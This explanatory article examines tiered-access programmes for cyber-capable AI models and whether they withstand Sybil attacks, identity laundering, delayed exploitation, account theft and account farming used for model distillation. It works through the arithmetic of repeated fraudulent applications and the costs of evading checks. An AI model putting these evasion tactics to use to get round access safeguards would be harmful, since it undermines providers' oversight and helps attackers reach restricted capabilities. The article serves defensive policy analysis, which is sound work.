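# Can tiered user trust for AI model access resist reputation gaming and Sybil attacks?

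## How tiered access to AI models works

Tiered access means giving users of the same AI service different capabilities or safeguards, depending on how much the provider trusts them. Each tier has its own entry requirements and safeguard settings. Safeguards are the refusals, classifiers and monitoring that stop or record harmful use. In a refusal, the model itself declines to answer. A classifier is a separate program that screens requests and replies and blocks those it scores as dangerous. Monitoring lets the provider review what a user did.

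As of December 2026, the two main programmes of this kind cover cybersecurity. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs the Cyber Verification Program (CVP), and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, runs Daybreak. Both let approved users use powerful models for work that the companies block for everyone else, so attackers have good reason to seek approval. An attacker might open accounts in bulk, apply under someone else's name, behave well until the provider trusts him, or break into a legitimately approved user's account. Banks, online marketplaces and peer-to-peer networks have dealt with versions of all these tactics for decades, with mixed results.

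### One request, two senders

Suppose researchers have published a flaw in one version of a web server's software, and a user asks a model to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control of the machine. The user might be on the security team of a hospital that runs the server. She would use the exploit to test whether the hospital is really vulnerable, and so decide whether to take the system down for patching tonight or wait until the weekend. But the same request could come from someone who wants to break in and steal the patient records. Both users can send exactly the same words, so even a perfect classifier that reads only the words can't tell them apart.

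Security people call work that serves both defenders and attackers "dual-use". A provider that can't tell which of them sent a request will tend to block both. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this problem as the reason the company's generally available models "block most cyber work". By August 2026, many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

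*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports results from an internal test of how often a model goes along with advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. OpenAI's general model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with the safeguards of Daybreak's lower tier, Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialist model that OpenAI offers only in the upper tier, Red, completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for the previous specialist model.

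The test measures the model's willingness to answer, so it doesn't show how much damage anyone could do with the answers. It does show that an impostor who wants advanced help has to reach Red. Blue switches off the system-level screening around the model, but that hardly matters for the requests in the test, because the model itself still refuses them. Blue does help with more routine work, such as analysing malware.

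### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

The CVP took its present form on 6 October 2026, when Anthropic merged two programmes it had run for about six months. Through Project Glasswing, organisations that secure critical software could use Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most cyber-capable model family. The original CVP let vetted security teams use the Opus and Sonnet models with looser safeguards. *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, describes the merger.

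Everyone in the new programme can use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but the safeguards allow different work at each tier. The details below come from Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as it stood in early December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, detection engineering, checking reported vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
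| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Review target | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

(Penetration testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission. A red team does the same while playing a realistic adversary.)

Defense Access requires little of applicants. An individual shows a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and details of the person applying. Both describe their security work, confirm some basic account security and accept the terms. The Reuters story described the eligible researchers as people with a record of reported vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's list of what to prepare for this tier doesn't include proof of such a record. The two-day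 review leaves little time to investigate applicants. A public profile on a bug bounty site, where companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, may speed it up.

For Red Team Access the evidence depends on the kind of applicant:

- A penetration testing firm needs one item in its own name. It can be a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, or authority to assign CVE numbers, or full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams, or a recognised testing accreditation.
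- A smaller firm with none of those needs a business registration at least one year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months.
- An in-house red team has to document its employer's security programme, for instance with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. It also names its lead, gives its headcount, confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and shows certificates, published work or a redacted test report.
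- A government red team supplies the same things as an in-house team, minus the proof of a security programme.

Fitting one of these descriptions doesn't guarantee approval. Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers. Applicants must show they are authorized to test such systems and explain what Red Team Access still prevents them from doing. Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government. Glasswing's members move into this tier and need no new approval for current models, according to the October version of Anthropic's help page, also titled *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

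In that October version, Anthropic also listed reasons for turning an organisation away. It may reject an applicant whose main business isn't defence or whose identity it can't confirm. It may also reject an applicant that is honest about itself, because of where the capability might end up. Anthropic considers whether someone could divert the access or a government could compel the organisation to share it, and takes more care with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

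An applicant that fails keeps access to the general models and any lower tier it qualified for, and can apply again after seven days. This lets a small firm supply a document it forgot, but it also lets an impostor who learns that one version of the story didn't work try a better one. Anthropic publishes no limit on the number of attempts.

Above the individual level, Anthropic approves organisations. It asks for identity details about the organisation and the person who submits the application. In the two upper tiers, the organisation can add only people from the team it named, and if it exceeds its cap on people, every workspace loses access until the number comes back down. But the organisation picks those people and attests to its own background checks. On the smaller Team plan, which can hold only Defense Access, approval automatically covers every user in the organisation.

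Approved members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, though organisations that already have an exemption for its most capable models can keep that exemption for internal work. Anthropic prohibits some uses in every tier: destroying data or devices on a large scale, flooding services to knock them offline, causing physical damage, extortion, and election interference. It also prohibits any request whose sender states a malicious purpose, but this rule does not catch attackers who hide their purpose. The company can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies.

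Members also can't pass the access on. Standard approval covers security work on an organisation's own systems, and serving customers requires separate approval for each service. Anthropic approves services in which staff use Claude and hand over finished, reviewed work, but it doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. The reason given in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) is that the riskiest behaviour happens when a user has direct access to a model and can steer it, while the risk is much lower when the user can receive only a specific output such as a patch.

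Approval for cyber work does not extend to the life sciences, where research can also be dual-use. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in place in every CVP tier, so a biologist with a legitimate need has to earn trust separately.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI started with a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which it described as an "identity and trust-based framework". In August 2026 it split access into two tiers, Blue and Red. Unlike Anthropic's tiers, these offer different models as well as different safeguards.

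Blue lowers refusals on some general-purpose models and suits work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. Red adds the specialist cyber models, for authorised penetration testing and vulnerability research. According to OpenAI's help page for Daybreak, by the end of November Blue lowered refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol but kept the standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, where lowering refusals requires Red.

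In practice there is a third level above Red, because Red members need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI launched on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as a tool for finding and validating exploitable vulnerabilities that stays within the scope researchers set. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reported for Fortune that OpenAI is at first offering it to a small number of customers because of concerns that it could greatly boost cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

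Individuals can apply only for Blue. A few hold Red as an exception, but OpenAI offers no way to apply for an exception. Individual applicants must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, pass an identity check and protect their account with a physical security key. OpenAI warns in its setup instructions that meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

OpenAI publishes much less than Anthropic about the evidence it wants from applicants. It weighs identity and "trust verification", risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. It may ask an organisation about its security capabilities and planned work. It doesn't define trust verification, and for Red it publishes nothing like Anthropic's list of certificates and registries. Publishing a checklist helps honest small firms prepare and lets outsiders assess the entry requirements,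 but it also helps impostors work out what to collect.

The rules after approval look similar. Under standard Daybreak access, OpenAI bans resale, proxying and any use by outside customers. It has a separate partner programme for customer-facing work. After approval, an administrator must still turn on the looser safeguards for particular users or projects, and some safeguards stay in place even in Red.

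### Identity, credentials and conduct

Under all this paperwork lie three different grounds for trusting someone, and each can fail without the others failing.

Both companies first ask users to verify their identity. Banks developed most of the methods under the name "know your customer" (KYC), which involves checking a customer's identity, ownership and purpose. Verification makes users accountable because the provider knows whom to ban, the police know whom to look for, and a second application under the same name stands out. It tells the provider very little about what a user intends, since criminals can also have valid passports.

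Professional credentials indicate whether an applicant has an ordinary reason to send alarming requests. A certified penetration tester, for example, routinely asks for exploits. Credentials also take time and money to acquire, so the holder has something to lose, but they don't show that any particular request is part of the holder's job.

Past conduct is the only direct evidence of how someone behaves. A reputation is a record of past conduct, or a score computed from it, that others use to predict future conduct, such as a seller's star rating. An AI provider could in principle build reputations for its customers from its own logs and move a customer up a tier after, for example, ten thousand harmless requests over two years.

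Neither company says that it does this. Anthropic's published requirements ask for a professional record, in the form of CVE credits, test reports, client references and bug bounty programmes with a year's history, all of which document conduct outside Claude. Conduct on Claude matters for withdrawal, since a member can lose access for violations there. But Anthropic lists no requirement about an applicant's past use of Claude, and a Defense member who wants Red Team Access must provide the same professional evidence as a newcomer.

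Companies that offer models through an API (the interface software uses to send requests to a model) usually sort customers into usage tiers by spending and account age, but neither appears among the published criteria for these programmes. Both programmes expect individuals to be on a paid plan, which is a very low bar, and OpenAI states that a purchase or commercial agreement alone doesn't guarantee access. Anthropic's one-year minimum applies to a small firm's business registration, not its Claude account, so the published rules don't exclude new accounts. OpenAI's undefined "trust verification" or either company's internal reviews could still take some account history into consideration. Under the published criteria, though, an attacker gains little from building up a clean usage history and would do better to build up a clean professional record.

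Marketplaces and peer-to-peer networks mostly compute trust from how users behave inside the system, and much of the research on gaming reputation is about that kind of score. For AI access in late 2026, that research applies mainly to what providers might build next and to the outside reputations they already use.

### How widely to grant access

Checking applicants well doesn't settle how many to let in. The usual vocabulary for that argument comes from IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a policy research group. It proposes "differential access", a strategy of shaping who gets advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. There are three approaches, and they grow stricter as the capability grows more dangerous:

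- **Promote Access**, for lower-risk capabilities: release them openly and push defenders to adopt them.
- **Manage Access**, for medium-risk capabilities: control distribution and put certain defenders first.
- **Deny by Default**, for higher-risk capabilities: keep them from everyone except selected defenders.

Some defenders get access even under the last of these. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a similar gradient but would have public bodies, not developers, administer the tiers.

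In spring 2026 the two companies were at different points on this scale. Anthropic gave Mythos only to the small Glasswing group. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it argued that a general release would need safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to avoid hindering defenders, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. OpenAI wanted to focus less on restricting what models can do and more on verifying who uses them, and it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

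The main argument for a restricted release is that it gives defenders a head start, which some researchers call an adaptation buffer. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) observe in *Beyond Glasswing* that AI speeds up finding flaws more than it speeds up fixing them. A developer has to test a patch for conflicts, and the administrators who install it have to test it again, because a bad update can do serious damage (a faulty one from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted airports in 2024). If everyone gets the flaw-finding model on the same day, attackers can use it at once while defenders are still testing and installing patches.

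There is some evidence that the head start had an effect. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to the Reuters story. But that figure doesn't measure how many were fixed, which was the concern behind the buffer.

Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that restricting access delays the benefits of new models, makes a developer's claims about its own model hard for outsiders to check, and creates a divide between organisations that have access and those that don't. The buffer it provides is also temporary, because models that anyone can download have tended to trail the frontier by about eight months, and rival states may build or steal equivalents.

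The case for broad release starts with hospitals, water utilities and ports. Attackers target them as well as large software firms, but a programme for a few dozen leading companies doesn't reach them directly. In August, OpenAI conceded that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from misuse or misalignment, but argued that getting them to defenders was worth that risk. Ee and Kraprayoon agree that these organisations are missing out but doubt that access alone would help them much. A hospital with two overworked IT staff can't do much with access to a cyber model. They would rather see governments and security vendors build finished tools and help install them. If they're right, good products could meet some of the demand for broad access, and a product that provides only patches would give an impostor much less than access to the model would.

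The companies have since become more alike in how they grant access. Anthropic now admits individuals on a consumer plan to Defense Access, with a two-day target, and OpenAI requires a second approval for its strongest cyber model. Each company uses something like all three approaches at once, with code review open to everyone, a middle tier for vetted users, and a top tier limited to a short list. Which capability belongs at which level is still disputed, and the answer keeps changing as models improve.

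Opening access to many people makes it harder to secure, because even an accurate check will make many mistakes. In an invented example, 20,000 people apply, 100 of them are malicious, and the check is right 95% of the time for both groups. It lets in 5 attackers (false acceptances) and turns away 995 honest applicants (false rejections). If the provider loosens the check to admit more of the 995, more attackers get in too. A provider with fifty large, well-known members can mostly avoid this problem by reviewing each one by hand, but one that wants to admit thousands of independent researchers can't.

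### Four ways in, and what it would mean to hold up

An attacker who wants a higher tier can go after it in four ways.

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many separate users. This gives the attacker more attempts at entry and spare accounts for when the provider bans one. It also lets him spread suspicious work thinly enough that no single account looks bad. Suppose one attacker submits twenty applications to the 95% check described above, and the provider fails to connect them. If each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, since a bad forgery tends to fail every time, but a check that stops most single applications can still be weak against an attacker who applies under many names.

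An attacker can present a false or borrowed identity. Identity laundering is harder to catch than outright forgery because the attacker wins approval through a real person or company that hides the true user. This front may be borrowed, bought or created for the purpose. Every document can be authentic, and the name on the evidence can match the name on the application, as Anthropic asks.

In delayed exploitation, an attacker behaves well until he is trusted and then abuses that trust. Under the current programmes, he would have to build his record mostly outside the AI service, by running a real testing business with real clients, which is slow and expensive. Abuse can also happen without long planning, because an honest firm can hire someone who misuses its access, or come under a new owner who does, after it has been approved.

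An attacker can also skip the application and use an account that someone else got approved, by stealing it, renting it, or already having a seat on it through work. This can happen even when the entry check worked perfectly. Providers use measures such as hardware keys and short-lived credentials, which make an approved account harder to steal but do less to stop an owner who is willing to share it.

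Whether tiers resist reputation gaming and Sybil attacks depends on the standard used. The strictest is that no attacker ever gets in, so a single bad approval counts as failure. Any programme with thousands of members will fail by that standard, and neither the providers nor the academic proponents of tiers promise to meet it. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* tells applicants that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and Toh and Jain say much the same about their own scheme.

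A second standard is whether getting approved access takes more than it is worth to an attacker. Let V be what he gains from the access beyond what he could do with the best model freely available to him, and let C be the money and effort needed to get the access and keep it long enough to use. The tier deters him if C is greater than V. This standard is more useful, partly because V shrinks over time. If open models follow about eight months behind, a tier has to protect a given capability for only about that long before moving on to the next. The standard also distinguishes between attackers who look identical on an application form, since running a plausible company for a year is too much trouble for most fraudsters but may be routine for an intelligence service.

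Some attackers will get in, so the third standard is how much they can do before the provider removes them. Seat caps, bans that apply in every tier, limits on reselling, and monitoring after approval are all meant to limit this, though monitoring needs the retained data. A tier could do badly at keeping impostors out but well on this standard if an impostor loses the account after three days, before finishing anything. A well-guarded top tier with 25 seats could do the reverse. An attacker may be very unlikely to get in, but one who does has the model with the fewest restrictions and sends requests that look a lot like everyone else's.

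## Why one attacker can appear as many users

An online service has only accounts, keys and names from which to work out how many people or organisations are behind them. The basic result on this problem comes from *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which showed that a system mostly can't do this without a central authority.

Douceur separates an entity, meaning whoever controls a computer on the network, from an identity, a representation that persists from one message to the next. A cryptographic key makes a good identity in that only its holder can sign with it, but one holder can generate a thousand keys. Earlier research had mostly tried to make identities hard to forge, but preventing forgery doesn't show that two identities belong to different people.

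Douceur also assumes network conditions that unrealistically favor the defender. Every message arrives, no one can force anyone else offline, and encryption works. A participant can learn about a newcomer by testing it, asking other participants, or asking an agency it trusts. Douceur assumes there is no such agency and examines what the other two methods can achieve.

### Why tests and vouching fail

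Two newcomers can prove they are distinct by doing something that one of them couldn't do alone, such as each solving a hard computational puzzle in the same minute. This works only if everyone has similar resources. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant the system wants to admit can present ρ identities, rounded down. If the puzzle has to be easy enough for an old laptop, an attacker with the computing power of 500 old laptops gets 500 identities, and making the puzzle harder would exclude the laptops' owners before it excluded him.

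That assumes everyone takes the test at once. If newcomers take it at different times, an attacker can pass, free up his machines and pass again under another name, as often as he likes. A live selfie check has the same weakness because it requires only a face and a few minutes, so one person can pass it repeatedly under different names unless somebody compares the pictures.

A system that admits any newcomer vouched for by q existing members is also vulnerable, because an attacker who controls q members can vouch for an unlimited number of fakes. With q = 10, ten colluding attackers are enough, and so is one attacker with the resources of eleven minimal participants. If honest members run their tests at different times, even the weakest attacker can split them into groups of q and get each group to vouch for a different identity. With 1,000 honest members and q = 10, that attacker gains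 100 identities.

A system could stop one attacker from appearing as many users if participants had nearly equal resources, if they all tested one another at the same time, and if the system required more users to vouch for each identity than there are attackers. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for any large system.

### What a central authority changes

A central authority can tie each identity to something outside the network, such as a passport, and keep a single register. When someone returns later under another name, the authority can match them to their existing record, so it doesn't have to test all users at the same time.

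An AI provider is a central authority in this sense. It decides which accounts exist and what each can do, so Douceur's impossibility result doesn't apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program or OpenAI's Daybreak. But the provider still depends on governments, company registries and vendors to establish who is behind each account. Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020) raise the general problem in *Who Watches the Watchmen?* when they ask, "Who verifies the verifier?" According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an outside company, Persona, collects and holds applicants' ID images and selfies. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* mentions checks against official business-registration or tax records.

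Douceur recognized that a system relying on others to identify its users can lose protection when they change how they do it. One example was CFS, a storage system that identified machines partly by their internet addresses. A proposed privacy feature for the next generation of addresses would have removed much of CFS's protection against fake identities without any change to CFS itself. Similarly, if a country began registering companies online in ten minutes with no checks, an AI provider that relies on company registration could face more fake applicants without changing its rules.

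The provider also has to decide how many accounts one document can support. Singh reported in Business Standard that in April 2025 OpenAI let one ID verify one organisation every 90 days, or about four a year. OpenAI now lets each person verify only one account or organisation, and warns that multiple attempts may lead to blocked access. Enforcing a limit per person requires detecting when a passport and a driver's licence belong to the same person.

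Phone numbers are a much weaker limit. OpenAI lets one number verify up to three accounts (*How many times can I use the same phone number*). *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how such sharing lowers an attacker's costs. If a number costs K and supports m accounts, and each account costs a further c, then g accounts cost K⌈g/m⌉ + gc (the brackets mean "round up"), compared with g(K + c) without sharing. At invented prices of $1 per number and 20 cents per account, 300 accounts cost $160 with three accounts per number, but a defender who assumed one number per account would estimate $360. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues found that this assumption overstates the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

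The same mistake is possible with better evidence than phone numbers. A small testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access partly by naming two certified testers. If ten firms could name the same two people, the cost of certification per firm would be a tenth of what it seems.

### SybilGuard's alternative

Some systems can't have a central authority, or don't want one. It may be hard to find an authority that users worldwide will trust, a central authority gives attackers a single target, and demands for sensitive information scare people away. For these reasons, *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) takes a different approach. It accepts that attackers can easily create fake identities, and counts the links between those identities and honest people.

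A graph can represent trust between users, with a point for each identity and a line between any two people who trust each other, such as colleagues or relatives. An attacker can add a million points in an afternoon, but to connect any of them to an honest user, he has to win that user's trust. Yu and colleagues call each such connection an attack edge. However many fake identities he creates, only a few attack edges connect them to the honest part of the graph.

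SybilGuard detects this shape with random routes. Each user sends a route of w steps out along each of their links, and every point on the way forwards it according to a fixed, randomly chosen table. A user accepts a stranger if most of the user's routes cross one of the stranger's. Honest people's routes nearly always cross, because the honest part of the graph is well connected. Routes from the fakes must cross an attack edge to reach that part, and the fixed tables make routes merge once they cross the same edge in the same direction. The protocol allows only w identities on each merged route. With g attack edges, an honest user therefore accepts at most g × w fakes, with high probability.

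In a simulated network of a million people with an average of 24 friends each, w was about 1,900. With 2,500 attack edges, which took roughly 100 attackers, honest users still accepted each other 99.8% of the time. But the cap on fakes is loose. Each attack edge can let in up to 1,900 fakes, so 2,500 edges can let in about 4.8 million, several times the honest population. The attacker can't raise the cap by buying more computers.

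Even this much depends on several assumptions:

- A link has to mean strong trust, and online acquaintances don't count.
- The honest network has to be "fast mixing", which means that a random walk soon loses any trace of where it started.
- Attackers can't have fooled or hacked too many honest users.
- The user doing the checking has to be honest.

The second one has caused problems. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), citing work by Schoenebeck and colleagues, reports that these methods fail against attacks at the edge of the network, where honest users have few connections.

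AI customers don't form a graph like this. They deal with the provider and mostly not with each other, so a map of their relationships would look like a wheel with spokes and no rim. The links a provider can see, such as a shared workspace or payment card, show common control at least as often as they show trust between independent people. A real red team of 75 people who joined through one contract would look just like 75 fakes behind one attack edge, and an honest freelance researcher might have no links at all. (Algorithms such as EigenTrust, which compute trust from users' ratings of each other, run into the same shortage.)

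A provider could try to build a graph by asking approved customers to vouch for new ones. People do join such schemes, but they can be small. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) describes a currency called Ğ1 whose web of trust had only 2,590 members in April 2020. Competing security firms may also be reluctant to vouch for each other, and a cap of 1,900 fakes per fooled customer would not protect a tier where one impostor is already a problem.

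### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

So the provider is left checking applications, and the attacker is free to send more of them. If each has an independent probability s of passing, the chance that at least one of n passes is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

With s = 5%, as in the earlier example, 45 applications give the attacker about a 90% chance of at least one approval. If a stricter check lowers s, the number of applications he needs rises only in proportion. For the same 90% chance, he needs 230 applications if s is 1% and about 2,300 if it is 0.1%. On average he needs 1/s applications to get his first approval, so if each one costs him $200 in documents and effort, he should expect to spend $4,000 against the 5% check and $20,000 against the 1% check.

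Everything changes if the provider can tell that applications belong together, from a reused photo, say, or the same payment card. Here is what happens to the same 45 applications at s = 5%:

| What the provider does | Chance of at least one approval |
| --- | --- |
| Judges all 45 separately | 90% |
| Sorts them into five groups of nine, with one verdict per group | 23% |
| Recognises all 45 as one applicant, with one verdict | 5% |
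| Judges them in turn, with a 20% chance after each rejection of spotting the campaign and refusing the rest | 21% |

The last row is the most realistic and the most encouraging for the defender. If d is the chance that a rejection exposes the campaign, the attacker's total chance of success can never exceed s / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − d)), however many applications he sends. With d = 20%, that ceiling is 21%. A modest ability to link applications can therefore help the defender more than a much better check of each one. However, the table understates the attacker's chances because it keeps s fixed, while a real attacker learns from his rejections.

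Linking applications can also hurt honest applicants. Ten students from the same security course might apply in the same week, from the same address, with the same wording in their applications. A provider that rejects linked applications together will turn away all ten.

Applications can also pass or fail together even if no one has linked them. Suppose the attacker makes all 45 forgeries from one template, which has a 5% chance of fooling the check. The expected number of approvals is 2.25, the same as if each application had an independent 5% chance, but now there is a 95% chance that none pass and a 5% chance that all 45 do. How bad that is depends on what the attacker wants the accounts for.

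### Many accounts or one

Some attackers need more replies than one account can get. Someone who wants to copy a model's abilities may need millions of its replies to train a rival, and rate limits force him to spread his requests across many accounts. If he wants 10 million replies in 30 days and each account can get 2,000 a day, he needs 167 accounts. According to the identity-security firm Okta, resellers already run large account networks, particularly in the Chinese-language market. Making accounts harder to get or easier to link to one another helps against this sort of attacker, and a defence that stops 90% of his accounts denies him most of the replies he needs.

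Other harms need only one account. The criminal who wanted an exploit for the hospital's web server needs one approval and perhaps one afternoon, so a defence that stops 44 of his 45 applications has still failed. Limiting him to one account doesn't help either.

Most research on Sybil attacks deals with the first kind of harm. Peer-to-peer systems often work as long as fewer than a third of participants are malicious, so Yu and colleagues only needed to limit the number of fake identities. The upper tiers of an AI service have no such tolerance for malicious users. Linking applications from the same person helps most there, because it takes away an attacker's extra tries.

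### One credential per person

An obvious way to stop one person from posing as many users is to give each person a single credential and require it at sign-up. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that protects privacy. An issuer, perhaps a government, checks that someone is a real person who hasn't already received a credential from it. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. The site receives a pseudonym that works only there, so it can detect a second sign-up by the same person, but it doesn't learn their name and can't link them to their accounts elsewhere. The issuer doesn't learn where they use the credential.

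The credentials would appeal to an AI provider mainly because they would make bans hard to evade. A person who lost his account couldn't simply open another, and 45 applications would take 45 people. The limit is a little looser if there are several competing issuers, which Adler and colleagues want so that none gets too much power, because one person could hold a credential from each. If a provider accepted credentials from four issuers, 12 people could supply the 45 applications.

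Adler and colleagues claim that the credential limits the scale of deception, not that it shows what its holder intends. Someone could still hand a verified dating profile to an AI agent and have it run a romance scam, but he would have one profile, not hundreds. Personhood credentials are therefore a reasonable defense against bulk extraction but a poor one against the hospital attacker. Anthropic and OpenAI already ask individual applicants for proof of legal identity, from which they learn more than they would from a personhood credential, so the credentials would add most among ordinary accounts below the cyber tiers.

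The credential also does not show that its holder is the user. The best evidence comes from Idena, a blockchain that launched in 2019 and paid every verified person a regular reward. Following Douceur's point about timing, its designers required all members to solve puzzles in the same two minutes, every one to three weeks, so that hardly anyone could keep up more than one account. They also discouraged account sales by locking up a fifth of each account's earnings. The seller could withdraw these earnings after the sale, which would destroy the account.

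Both measures worked, but the system still failed. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes how operators recruited real people to solve the puzzles and took control of their accounts. One operator in Indonesia had more than 1,400 paid accounts. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of all accounts. The reward that kept this going was often only $2 to $14 a session. Nikulin founded Idena, so the paper is partly an insider's account of his own project's failure.

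Idena is an imperfect comparison because it paid people for having an identity, which AI providers don't do, and it never asked for their legal names. Someone who lends his passport to a stranger takes a bigger risk and would probably want more money. But if people would sit for an AI provider's check at $14 each, 45 of them would cost $630. Adler and colleagues expect such "authentication farms" wherever a person can quietly lend out a credential, and they propose expiry dates and regular re-checks. Idena re-checked people at least every three weeks, but the operators paid them to come back.

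Later designs have the same gap. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that World ID, which relies on an iris scan, guarantees one credential per human only as long as nobody can resell it, share it or hand it to a bot. Its holders can also register many AI agents under one ID, according to Quartz, so a provider would have to limit use per person, not per agent. *Clear Human Web* (2026) describes tokens that a state issues to each person in limited numbers per site and period. These are better for privacy because they give the site no lasting pseudonym, but the site can't use them to recognise someone it has banned.

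Few people have a proof-of-human credential. World, which issues one, had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024 and was still struggling to persuade ordinary internet users to join in April 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). A provider that required World's credential today would turn away far more honest customers than attackers.

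## Account farms and the resale of AI access

Account farming means creating or buying accounts in bulk to use, age or resell them. On AI services, the documented cases mostly involve ordinary accounts, which require much less proof than access to the cyber tiers. Some of the demand comes from AI companies that want millions of replies from a rival's model. The rest comes from people who just want to use the model, because its maker doesn't sell it in their country or because they want it cheaper. The same resellers often serve both groups.

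### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. But Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and doesn't let anyone train a competing model on Claude's outputs without permission, so a Chinese lab that wants to distill Claude needs accounts that hide who is using them.

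In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, in a letter to two US senators, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign, which ran from 22 April to 5 June. Freifeld (2026) reported on the letter for Reuters in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The averages below come from dividing Anthropic's figures.

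| Laboratory | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude | Average per account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | |
| Moonshot AI | Hundreds | Over 3.4 million | Over 3,400 |
| MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | |
| Those three together | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 700 |
| Alibaba | Almost 25,000 | Over 28.8 million | About 1,150 |

The averages are surprisingly low. The Alibaba campaign lasted 45 days, so its accounts averaged about 26 exchanges a day, and many honest programmers use Claude more than that. A usage limit strict enough to stop those accounts would also have stopped many paying customers. But usage varied widely between accounts. Moonshot's were clearly much busier than most, and others may have lasted only a few days before Anthropic banned them.

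Distillation doesn't always require an account farm. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by AsiaOne, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University improved one of Alibaba's models with 10,750 training examples built from about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1. One busy account could collect that many answers in a few weeks. Making accounts scarce therefore hampers copying on the scale of the MiniMax campaign, but it does little to stop someone who wants to copy one narrow skill.

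The clearest evidence of farming in Anthropic's disclosure is a single proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to spot, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these accounts were among the 24,000 used in the three campaigns. If most were, one reseller supplied most of the accounts for those campaigns.

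Anthropic did the counting itself and hasn't published the underlying data. It says it identified the laboratories "with high confidence" from internet addresses, request metadata and other technical traces, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. It also has an interest in the result, since it competes with these laboratories and supports the export controls that its findings help justify.

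Anthropic can tell that thousands of accounts are acting together much more easily than it can tell who is behind them, especially when a reseller mixes several customers' requests. The evidence of coordination matters more for judging sign-up checks, because thousands of fraudulent accounts got through even if Anthropic named the wrong laboratory.

OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks in February, and Google said one involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. In April, a White House memo accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

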